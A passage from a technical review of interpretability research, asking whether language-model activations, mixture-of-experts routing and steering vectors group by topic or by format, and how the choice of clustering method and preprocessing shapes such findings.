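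Coskun and colleagues gave Llama four worked examples, didn't fine-tune it, and got a score of 0.62, compared with less than 0.05 in the earlier study by Doimo and colleagues. Easier questions and a different clustering method may explain the higher score. Coskun and colleagues used k-means, which had to divide the activations into four groups. The method Doimo and colleagues used could merge all the answers into one large cluster, and with five examples it put 70% of the questions in a single cluster.

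Coskun and colleagues also spread the variance of the activations more evenly across the dimensions at the layer where the clusters appeared. This broke up the clusters and made the answers less accurate. The model may therefore need this structure to answer well, although the change could also have damaged other information.

Even when the late clusters follow the answer, the activations may contain information about the question's subject. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) points out that questions can cluster along the directions that carry the answer while remaining separate along others. The clusters would then show only which difference is largest at that depth.

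Grammar doesn't follow a simple path from early to late layers either. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that small classifiers can identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from SAE features about equally well at every layer. Liu and Han also found that the amount of context their ICA directions need shifts only gradually with depth. A property can therefore remain readable throughout the network even if it dominates the distances between activations at only a few layers.

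Clusters in code models also change gradually from layer to layer. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* reports on three models. For CodeBERT, the researchers used k-means to form 350 clusters in each of its 12 layers. Besides clusters based on spelling in the early layers, they found clusters that matched syntactic categories. These were most common in the early and middle layers, and then levelled off or became slightly rarer.

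However, syntax was still very prominent in CodeBERT's last layer, where 328 of the 350 clusters had at least 90% of their tokens in one syntactic category. Some clusters also had a clear meaning, such as one containing the mathematical functions "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow". Those functions also share a syntactic role, since an opening bracket usually follows each of them. One cluster can therefore count as both semantic and syntactic.

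The researchers removed the most frequent tokens, such as "int", semicolons and curly brackets, because these formed large clusters that they considered uninformative. These tokens mostly mark the structure of code, so the results probably understate how much of the data clusters by form.

Fine-tuning also changed the clusters. After the researchers trained CodeBERT to label syntax, 341 clusters matched a syntactic category, compared with 295 after they trained it to identify programming languages. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's text reports two or three unmatched clusters for language identification, while its table reports 55 at the same 90% threshold.

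The effect of depth may also depend on the kind of text. At layers 4, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Rumbelow found 58, 73 and 89 regions for chatbot conversations, but 44, 42 and 42 for code. Mathematics had the most regions at layer 12, with counts of 50, 62 and 54 across the three layers. Later layers may divide conversations more finely, but not code. However, the method stopped as soon as one batch of text produced no new regions, so a longer run might have found more.

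### Which features occur in the same documents

Researchers can also change scale by looking at longer stretches of text. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped SAE features that tend to be active in the same part of a document. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B and divided them into blocks of 256 tokens. For each block, they recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active at any point. Two features could therefore count as active together even if they responded to different words in the block.

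The best of their measures for this was the phi coefficient. Let m₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second is. Then

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)).

For example, suppose two features are each active in 10 of 100 blocks, and both are active in 8 of them. Each is then active without the other in 2 blocks, and neither is active in 88, so φ is about 0.78. If the features were independent, φ would be about 0.

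Li and colleagues divided the features into groups, which they call lobes, whose members have high phi coefficients with one another. With two lobes, one was most active in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The dialogue lobe covered both chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, which have little subject matter in common.

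At this scale, the lobes look more like kinds of text than topics. But Li and colleagues took their labels from the names of the Pile's component collections, most of which are defined by source. A lobe that responded to politics in chat, news and scientific papers would be hard to recognise from those names. The lobes probably also contain features for both topic and structure, because a chemistry paper activates features for molecules as well as features for citations.

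Coarse groups don't always follow the kind of text, though. Wettig's 24 clusters of whole web pages mainly followed topic, so the result depends on what researchers cluster as well as on the scale.

The phi coefficient doesn't depend on features' directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions. They clustered the features again by cosine similarity and compared the two groupings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show how closely the groupings match, because with so many features even a weak relationship could produce a result this large.

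Li and colleagues looked at a much smaller scale, that of relations between pairs of words. If the model represents "capital of" as a single direction, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". Their first search among the SAE features found mostly noise. In the activations of the earliest layer, they found that these steps varied most with word length.

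They then used pairs with known relations to find the directions that best separated one relation from another, and discarded the rest. The steps now formed much tighter groups. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the method chooses directions that separate the known groups. Still, the result is a real case of the problem in Rumbelow's colour example, where a surface property with a large weight hides differences in meaning.

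### When the model does the grouping

A mixture-of-experts model divides up its own activations. Many of its layers have several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small network called the router sends each token to a few experts, which saves computation because the others don't run.

The router usually has one vector r_i for each expert i, and gives a token's activation x the score r_i · x. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, as it turns token scores into probabilities at the end of the model, and the router selects the experts with the largest weights. The layer adds the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's weight. With three experts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a model that uses two experts per token runs only the first two.

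The router assigns each activation to the groups whose vectors match it best, as in k-means, but an activation can belong to several groups at once. Training usually penalises a router that overuses some experts, which keeps the groups fairly even in size. A router could therefore split a large natural cluster between several experts to balance the load.

Mixtral is an open model that sends each token to two of eight experts. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that these experts showed no clear division by topic but some regularity in syntax. Other researchers found experts that specialised in broad domains such as biology or code. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that both descriptions are incomplete and that most experts perform narrow tasks.

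They studied hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the residual stream, then asked a language model to describe what the expert did. They tested each description by having another model use it to predict which passages activated the expert. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and layer | What the expert responds to | What it makes more likely |
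|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Parts of chemical and biological words, such as "amine" | Further parts of rare words |
| ERNIE 4.5, layer 15 | Joining words such as "and" | Words that complete the phrase, such as "alike" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal documents | "Patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Rules of role-playing games | "Damage Reduction" after "DR" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Formatting commands in LaTeX | Closing brackets |
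| Qwen3 30B, layer 44 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts | Place names and census boilerplate |

The first two experts and the one for LaTeX deal with form. The others are harder to classify. Herbst and colleagues call the patent expert semantic, but patents have stock phrases as well as a subject, and the Iranian expert supports both place names and boilerplate. The researchers describe a loose progression from word parts to syntax, then to domain knowledge and finally to formatting, though the patent expert appears as early as layer 4.

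To check these descriptions, they wrote new sentences that should activate particular OLMoE experts and make a certain word more likely. In one, "the" in "the elephant in the room" should activate an expert that makes "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the intended word. In sentences written for other experts, it received no token 80% of the time. But OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so a randomly chosen expert would not receive a given token 87.5% of the time. The successes on the intended sentences are therefore much better evidence for the descriptions than the 80% figure.

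Herbst and colleagues also divided the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar tokens and measured how far each expert's choice of groups differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. A finer division can reveal differences that a coarser one hides, so some increase was likely in any case. But an expert that covered all of biology evenly would show little increase, so the large increase is evidence of narrow specialisation.

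### Narrow tasks, but several per expert

An expert that does one narrow task may also do others. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found, for each expert, the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled one subject, its features should fall into one group, while features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

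Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but they don't seem to have one subject each. The test could exaggerate how mixed their subjects are, because it compares the meanings of the descriptions. An expert that closed brackets in physics papers, tax tables and computer code would have one task, but its features might belong to three groups.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why experts might combine unrelated material. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. Load balancing also encourages mixing, because a batch of text that covers only a few subjects still has to use all the experts. If experts do combine unrelated material, Herbst and colleagues may have found such clear descriptions because the 20 passages with an expert's largest contributions show only its most prominent task.

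The experts' internal neurons provide more direct evidence that words and their surroundings both matter. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the neurons that OLMoE uses most for different collections of text. The overlap between collections was about 24% for all tokens and 48% for only the tokens that occur in every collection. So vocabulary explains some of the difference, but the model still uses different neurons for the same token in different collections. These collections can differ in subject and format, so the remaining difference could come from either.

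Whether a router sorts single tokens or whole sequences also seems to affect what its experts specialise in. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), Fan and colleagues found in 2024 that routing each token separately often produces experts in shallow syntax, while routing whole sequences produces experts that specialise more in subject matter. This resembles the contrast between Liu's clusters of single tokens and Wettig's clusters of whole web pages. Combining many tokens reduces the influence of individual commas and brackets, but topic and overall format both usually stay the same throughout a page, so combining tokens doesn't by itself explain why topic would matter more.

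## Experiments that vary topic and format separately

Patents differ from recipes in both subject and layout, so a cluster of patents in an ordinary corpus could reflect either one, no matter how many patents the corpus contains. To separate the two, researchers need texts in which subject and layout vary independently.

The usual solution is a crossed design, in which every topic appears in every format. For example, chemistry, history and cookery might each appear as a quiz, a textbook page and a chat. Each topic then has the same mix of formats, so if the activations group by topic, format can't be the reason.

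These experiments mainly compare pairs of texts that share only a topic, such as a chemistry quiz and a chemistry textbook, with pairs that share only a format, such as a chemistry quiz and a history quiz. If the activations of same-topic pairs are more similar on average, topic has a larger effect on them than format, and vice versa. Pairs that share neither provide a baseline, which is necessary because even activations from unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity.

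The result holds only for the topics and formats tested. A researcher who compares chemistry with medieval poetry, but varies the format only by changing "Q:" to "Question:", will probably find that topic matters more. There is no common unit for checking whether the topics differ as much as the formats do.

### Matched texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third post in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, comes fairly close to a crossed design. Its author used a language model to help write 688 short texts, grouped into 241 sets across seven categories. Most sets express the same thing in three forms, such as "3^2", "three squared" and "three to the power of two". The author then ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B and recorded which SAE features activated at four layers of each model.

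For each combination of category and form, the author looked for "specialist" features, which respond strongly to many texts of that kind and to few texts in other categories. The author then compared the top five specialists for two forms of the same category using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. One shared feature gives about 0.11, and two give 0.25. The average was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs of forms had no specialists in common. The author concludes that specialists detect surface form rather than meaning.

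The full set of feature activations gave a different result. In GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.50 for texts in the same category but different forms, and 0.14 for texts in different categories. In Gemma, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70 in the post's summary table, but 0.93 and 0.80 in the post's text. The author also calculated silhouette scores, which compare each text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by category scored 0.04 higher than grouping by form in GPT-2, and 0.08 higher in Gemma. The category clusters appeared at every tested layer of GPT-2, but only at the last layer of Gemma.

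The two results are compatible, because a few very selective features can follow form while thousands of others follow meaning, but neither result is as clear as it looks. The post compares its Jaccard similarity of 0.15 with 1, the score of perfect detectors of meaning. But 0.15 is well above chance, since two random lists of five features from GPT-2's dictionary of 24,576 would almost never overlap. A better comparison would be the overlap between specialists for the same form in different categories, which the post doesn't report.

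That comparison would be difficult with these texts, because the forms change with the category. Emojis appear only in the social-media category, and French only in the non-English one. The categories "Python", "formal" and "conversational" describe a format or style rather than a topic, so clusters that follow them could support the constraint view. The mathematical texts are the best evidence that clusters follow meaning, since "3^2" and "three squared" have almost no characters in common.

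The author is moderately confident that the method is sound and that the findings apply to other models. That seems about right for a study of a few hundred short texts.

### One kind of problem in fifteen notations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier*, found the opposite using texts that differed much more in form. They generated 100 logic circuits, each with 12 to 16 gates, and asked how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. They wrote each problem in 15 notations, including plain English, Boolean expressions and a matrix of connections.

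Yang and colleagues gave the problems to Qwen3-32B and averaged the activations over all tokens in each prompt. The averages formed a separate cluster for each notation. At the last layer, the silhouette score for grouping by notation was 0.93, and differences between notations accounted for 96.8% of the variance. The score was at least 0.82 at all five depths they sampled. They conclude that the geometry depends mainly on how a question is written rather than on its content.

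However, the score was already 0.94 at layer 0, before the model had processed the text. There, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so the average depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often each appears. The notations use different symbols, and each prompt names its notation at the start, so even averages of random token vectors would form separate clusters. Some of this separation may carry over to the last layer through the residual stream.

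The problems' content also hardly varied, because every prompt asked the same question about a similar circuit. Railway networks can also be written as lists, matrices or plain English, and including them would have made it possible to compare the effect of subject with that of notation.

Notation does affect how well the model solves problems, though. Qwen3-32B solved all the problems written as Boolean expressions, but only 12.5% of those written as a trace of signals through the circuit. Much smaller changes can matter too. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied details such as spacing and punctuation across 320 formats. On a typical task, the gap between the best and worst formats was 17 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 for GPT-3.5.

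The same study trained classifiers to identify ten prompt formats from the top principal components of the last layer's activations. These are the directions in which the activations vary most, so a format that can be identified from them accounts for a good share of the variance. But each test used prompts from a single task, so the variance came from differences between formats and between individual examples, and the tests couldn't compare the effect of format with that of topic.

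In *Entropy-Lens* (2025), researchers varied both topic and format by having models write poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on a range of topics. They recorded the entropy of the models' token predictions, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and the resulting profiles clustered by format. However, entropy doesn't depend on which tokens are likely, so confident predictions of "purr" and "tax" can have the same entropy. The data therefore omit most of what distinguishes one topic from another. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that format explained an apparent separation between modes of reasoning.

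### Function vectors and concept vectors

The matched texts suggested that different parts of one model's activations can follow different properties. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested this more directly with attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Each prompt gave examples of a relation, such as antonyms, for the model to continue. The same relation appeared in open-ended questions in English and in another language, and in multiple-choice questions.

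They first extracted function vectors, a method from earlier work by Eric Todd and colleagues. One prompt might contain "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "clean". A corrupted version replaces "hot" and "big" with "house" and "eagle", so the examples no longer show a relation. The researchers run the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The effect of the head is

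P("dirty" | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | corrupted prompt).

The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest average effects, 20 heads in the smaller model and 100 in the larger.

Concept vectors use a different set of heads. For each head, the researchers made a table of the similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They made a second table with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for the rest. A head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads.

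Function vectors for antonyms stayed similar when the language changed, but not when the questions became multiple-choice. The vectors for multiple-choice antonym questions instead grouped with those for multiple-choice questions about categories, such as "table → furniture". Concept vectors changed less in both cases. Their average similarity for the same relation was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

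Concept vectors group prompts by relation partly because the researchers looked for heads that do this. The discovery is that such heads exist, though they don't seem to exist for every relation. No head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next", compared with a maximum of 0.75 for the verbal relations. The result for function vectors isn't circular in this way, because those heads were chosen for their effect on the answer, not for grouping prompts by format.

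*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), by the same researchers, extends this work and has the cleanest crossed design of these studies. It tested the two Llama models and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations in three formats, with 50 prompts per combination. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though question type still had some influence.

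The two kinds of vector came from heads at similar depths, but mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for each kind had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

To test what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally favours the French translation and gives "sweet" a probability of 2%. They added an antonym vector to the activation at the last token and recorded which tokens gained the most probability:

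| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector, gain in percentage points | Concept vector, gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions in English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open-ended questions in French | "su", 31; "dou", 27 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

"Su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector encoded both the relation and the language or layout of its source, while the concept vector encoded mainly the relation. Over the full set of relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

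Concept vectors had done less well in the 2025 experiments. Neither concept vectors nor function vectors had much effect when they came from multiple-choice questions. The later study tuned the number of heads and the strength of the push for each model, which may explain the improvement. Concept vectors also did little when the prompt contained no examples. Under that condition, the larger Llama model in the 2025 study succeeded 58% of the time with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors.

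These results are some of the best controlled evidence for the constraint view. The answer to a multiple-choice question has to be one of four letters, while the answer to an open-ended question has to be a word, so function vectors that group by question type are grouping by a limit on what can come next. These vectors also come from the heads with the largest measured effect on the answer. However, both kinds of vector combine the outputs of selected heads, and neither shows how the complete activations would cluster.

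### Keywords and constructs in code

Programming languages make it easier to separate a word from its grammatical role. In Python, "break" can end a loop, but it can also appear in a comment, where it does nothing. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) used this to test whether a model detects a construct or only its keyword. The model was a small eight-layer transformer from OpenAI, trained on Python and designed so that most of its neurons are inactive on any given input.

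Wilam generated 63,800 short programs that combined 43 syntactic constructs with 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list". The variable names came from five fields, including finance and biology, so the subject changed while the construct stayed the same. Wilam kept the neurons that were active for a construct whichever object it appeared with, then removed those that also responded to the keyword alone in a comment, a string or a variable name. The paper reports 1,276 combinations, but 43 × 63 is 2,709, so it isn't clear that every construct appeared with every object.

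At layer 5, with a low threshold for counting a neuron as active, these neurons made up 30% of the total for six simple statements combined, 9% for other constructs with keywords, and 3% for built-in objects. With a much higher threshold, the shares were 62.5% (10 of 16 neurons), 58% and zero. The strongest responses to syntactic constructs therefore mostly reflect more than the keyword, but the neuron counts are small.

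The six statements are two forms of "import", plus "break", "continue", "pass" and "assert". Their neurons formed one cluster at layer 3, and at later layers the statements remained closer to each other than to other constructs. Their meanings have little in common, but each fits on a single line and needs no indented block after it. Wilam takes this as evidence that the model organises code by computational structure.

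That explanation doesn't fit "return", which also needs no indented block but which Wilam puts in another group with "for" and "while". In valid Python, "break" and "continue" must also appear inside a loop, so some of their neurons might respond to the surrounding loop. The study made no interventions to check this. Its results favour structure over vocabulary, but its "concepts" are pieces of syntax, so it didn't test structure against subject matter.

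In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo kept the meaning of code fixed and changed its syntax. They studied how Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B track a variable's type, such as whether it holds a whole number. Python, Java and Go declare types differently, but each model had attention heads that moved information from the type to the variable's name in all three languages.

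North and colleagues trained each probe on a single language to read a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. The probes usually worked on the other languages too, with accuracy of at least 95% in Llama and GPT-J and between 72% and 99% in Pythia. When the researchers switched off the shared heads, the accuracy of probes trained and tested on Python fell from 100% to between 30% and 55%. Some of the Java and Go probes still worked well in their own languages, which suggests that the models also keep information specific to each syntax.

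Part of this transfer could come from shared vocabulary. All three languages use "int" for whole numbers, so an attention head that just copied the word would help a probe in each of them. Like the regression on belief states, the probes find only certain directions, so the full activations could still cluster by language.

### Words that move within a prompt

Another way to separate meaning from structure is to put familiar words in a new order. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They generated a long sequence by repeatedly moving from one word to a neighbouring one. The grid worked like a small grammar because each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours.

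They gave these sequences to Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the recent activations for each word. Once the model had read enough of the sequence, the averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid along their top two principal components. In another experiment, the words were arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other at layer 26, as they were on the ring. In early layers, the meanings learned in training had more influence than the order in the prompt, but in later layers they had less.

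To measure the change, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²,

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing valid next words.

The arrangement differs from the one the convexity argument predicts, so it supports the constraint view less clearly than it seems to. On a square grid, words two steps apart can have the same next word, but neighbouring words can't, because they never have a neighbour in common. If vectors depended only on what could come next, "apple" should be closer to words two steps away than to its neighbours. The observed grid could instead arise if attention mixed some of the previous word's vector into the current one, since the previous word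 is always a neighbour. Plate raised the same objection to Elman's tree.

The result changed when the words had strong associations with each other. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the normal weekly cycle remained in the top two principal components at layer 21, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day according to the new order. As with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model apparently used a structure that didn't dominate its activations.

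According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), activations come to match the structure in the prompt, but models often can't apply that structure flexibly. One test put an instruction between the sequence and the prediction, so the model had to use the structure several tokens later.

### Which property dominated

No property dominated everywhere, and in several studies the result changed with the measure:

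| Study | Model and layer | Measure | What dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* | GPT-2 Small, all tested layers; Gemma 2 9B, last layer | All SAE features | Category, a mixture of topic and style |
| *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B | Five most selective SAE features | Form, according to the author |
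| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, five depths from layer 0 to 64 | Activations averaged over each prompt | Notation |
| *Entropy-Lens* | Several models | Entropy of token predictions | Format |
| Opiełka and colleagues (2026) | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, selected heads | Function vectors | Question format |
| Opiełka and colleagues (2026) | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, selected heads | Concept vectors | Relation between words |
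| Wilam | Sparse Python model, layer 5 | Neurons with the strongest responses to syntactic constructs | Construct over keyword |
| North and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, after the shared heads | Probes tested on other programming languages | Variable type was shared; dominance not tested |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26, unrelated words | Top two principal components | Order in the prompt |
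| Park, Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21, days of the week | Top two principal components | Meaning from training |

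## How the clustering method shapes the answer

In several of the crossed experiments, the same texts grouped by topic under one measure and by format under another. The choice of clustering method can have the same effect, even when the vectors are identical.

Take 100 activations, 25 from each of four kinds of text. Each activation has only two numbers. The first depends on the format and the second on the topic:

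| | Chemistry | History |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Textbook | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) |

Activations vary slightly around these positions. They clearly reflect both format and topic, but changing the format moves an activation by 3, compared with 1 for changing the topic.

### K-means

K-means requires choosing the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k centroids, often at randomly chosen activations. It assigns every activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its activations, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimize the squared distances between activations and their centroids, so each cluster is a set of points around a shared mean.

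With k = 2, the best centroids are (1.5, 0) for quizzes and (−1.5, 0) for textbooks. Every activation is about 0.5 from its centroid, so the squared error is about 0.25 per point. Splitting by topic would put the centroids at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), with a squared error of 1.5² = 2.25 per point. K-means minimizes squared error, so it groups the activations by format.

K-means occasionally groups the activations by topic instead. For example, if the starting centroids are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), each activation is already nearest to the centroid for its topic, so the centroids don't move. Researchers usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest error.

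With k = 3, the best solution splits one format by topic and leaves the other whole, so a researcher might find separate clusters for chemistry and history quizzes but only one for textbooks. With k = 4, k-means finds all four groups, and the error is close to zero.

The researcher could also subtract each format's mean from its activations before clustering. Every activation would then be near (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5), and k = 2 would return topics. The first k = 2 run shows which property produces the larger distances, and the run after subtraction shows whether topics separate once format no longer varies. Someone could publish either result as what the model "clusters by".

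### Hierarchical clustering and threshold graphs

Hierarchical clustering starts with each activation in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. A linkage rule defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each group.

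All three rules give the same result here. The 25 activations of each kind join first. The two kinds of quiz then join at a distance of about 1, as do the two kinds of textbook, and the quizzes join the textbooks at about 3. Cutting the tree at 2 separates quizzes from textbooks, and cutting it at 0.5 separates all four kinds, but no cut gives a group that contains all the chemistry and nothing else.

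A threshold graph links every pair of activations closer than a chosen distance, and each connected component is a group. A threshold of 0.5 gives four components, a threshold of 2 gives two, one for each format, and a threshold of 3.5 gives one. Cutting a single-linkage tree at the same distance gives the same groups.

A component needs only a chain of links, so a few texts can change the result. Suppose the sample also includes six chemistry texts that mix the two formats, such as textbook chapters with review questions, spaced evenly between the chemistry textbooks and the chemistry quizzes. The gaps between neighbours are then 3/7, or about 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, all the chemistry texts form one component, while history quizzes and history textbooks stay in separate components. The model would seem to have a concept of chemistry but none of history. K-means with k = 2 would still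 split the data by format.

### Scoring the match

The adjusted Rand index, the score that Doimo and colleagues used on exam questions, comes from counting pairs of activations. Let N be the total number of pairs, P the number that the clustering puts together, Q the number that share a label, and a the number that do both. The index is

(a − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N).

PQ/N is the value of a expected by chance, given the sizes of the groups.

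The 100 activations form 4,950 pairs. Clustering by format puts 2,450 of these pairs in the same cluster, and 2,450 pairs share a topic. Only 1,200 pairs share both a cluster and a topic, slightly fewer than the 1,213 expected by chance, so the score against topic is −0.01.

| Method | Groups found | Match with format | Match with topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, k = 2 | Formats | 1 | −0.01 |
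| K-means, k = 4 | All four kinds | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| K-means, k = 2, format means subtracted | Topics | −0.01 | 1 |
| Threshold 0.5 | All four kinds | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Threshold 2 | Formats | 1 | −0.01 |
| Threshold 3.5 | One group | 0 | 0 |

With k = 4, no cluster mixes topics or formats, but the index is only 0.49 for both topic and format because it penalises clusters that are finer than the labels. If k-means split each kind of text into five equal parts, all 20 clusters would still be pure, but the index would fall to 0.08. A low score can therefore mean that the clusters are too fine rather than unrelated to the label. This affects comparisons between layers, such as those by Doimo and colleagues, whose method found far fewer clusters in the later layers.

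### Repeated text

Threshold graphs tend to pick out boilerplate. Documents that open with the same text, such as a licence or "Q:", have identical activations throughout that text. If different text comes before the licence, the activations will differ somewhat, but probably less as the shared text gets longer. Copies of the licence therefore link to each other at almost any threshold.

Boilerplate stands out at both strict and loose thresholds. Ordinary prose rarely repeats itself as closely, so at a strict threshold most of its activations have no links. At a loose threshold, they have enough links to form chains, and most of them end up in one large component, like the one that holds 83% of the activations in Liu's graph. Topics would appear as components only at a threshold wider than the gaps within each topic but narrower than the gaps between topics, and such a threshold may not exist.

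Duplicates can distort k-means too, because each copy adds to the squared error. If we add 20 copies of a licence to the 100 activations, 4 units away along a third axis, the smallest total error with k = 2 is 250, which comes from putting the licences in one cluster and everything else in the other. Splitting by format and adding the licences to one of the two clusters gives 286. With a single copy of the licence, splitting by format would again be best, with an error of about 43.

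Removing the duplicates and repeating the analysis would be a useful check. The search for duplicates should compare the text before each sampled token, since later text can't affect its activation. For example, a researcher could keep one activation for each distinct run of 50 preceding tokens, drop passages that share most of their five-word sequences with one already in the sample, and then rebuild the graph at the original threshold and several others.

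The licence component would shrink to a few points almost by definition, so its disappearance would not be very informative. The colons after "Q" would be a better test. If they still formed a component when each followed a different passage, repeated text couldn't explain it. If they scattered, the second-ranked component in Liu's graph was probably a collection of near-copies.

Flyxion's description of how Liu built the graph doesn't mention removing duplicates. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, which clusters Qwen's activations, describes removing duplicates from the snippets shown to the judging model, but not from the activations that formed the clusters.

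### Preparing the vectors

Researchers usually transform activations before they cluster them, and each transformation can change which property dominates.

Centring (subtracting the mean activation) matters most for cosine similarity. Suppose all 100 activations also have a value of 10 on a third axis. Even the least similar kinds of text then have a cosine similarity of 0.951, so a threshold of 0.95 puts all the texts in one cluster. Centring removes this shared value. Two quizzes on different topics then have a similarity of 0.8, while a chemistry quiz and a chemistry textbook have a similarity of −0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the formats.

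Rumbelow centred activations for this reason, but found that the algorithm can also create giant regions. When each region's centre moved to the running mean of its members, some regions drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. Using fixed examples as the centres avoided this.

Scaling vectors to length 1 removes differences in length. Li and colleagues point out that two steps between pairs of words can then fall in one cluster if they have the same direction, even if their original lengths differed.

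Whitening gives every direction equal variance. It would move the four kinds of text to (±1, ±1), where splitting by format and splitting by topic both give a squared error of 1 per point. Random variation would then decide which split k-means returns with k = 2. Whitening can help find both properties, but it discards the difference in size needed to judge which one dominates. It also enlarges directions that contain mostly noise.

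A few dimensions can also overwhelm the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied unusually large values that occur in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component (the direction in which activations vary most) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

A single extreme activation could severely distort k-means. If one of the 100 activations had a value of 100 on a third axis, k-means with k = 2 would put it alone in one cluster and the other 99 in the second. This split would explain over 97% of the variance without separating formats or topics. Scaling activations to length 1 reduces the problem by limiting how far one can be from the rest.

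Delisle and Tan deal with massive activations by removing the first principal component before they train an SAE, then adding it back to the SAE's output. The same step could help with clustering, but it could also change what the clusters follow. In the example without the extreme value, the first principal component is the format axis, so removing it would make k-means cluster by topic. Before removing the component, a researcher should check which tokens have extreme values along it, in case it represents something other than massive activations.

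### Which tokens and which text

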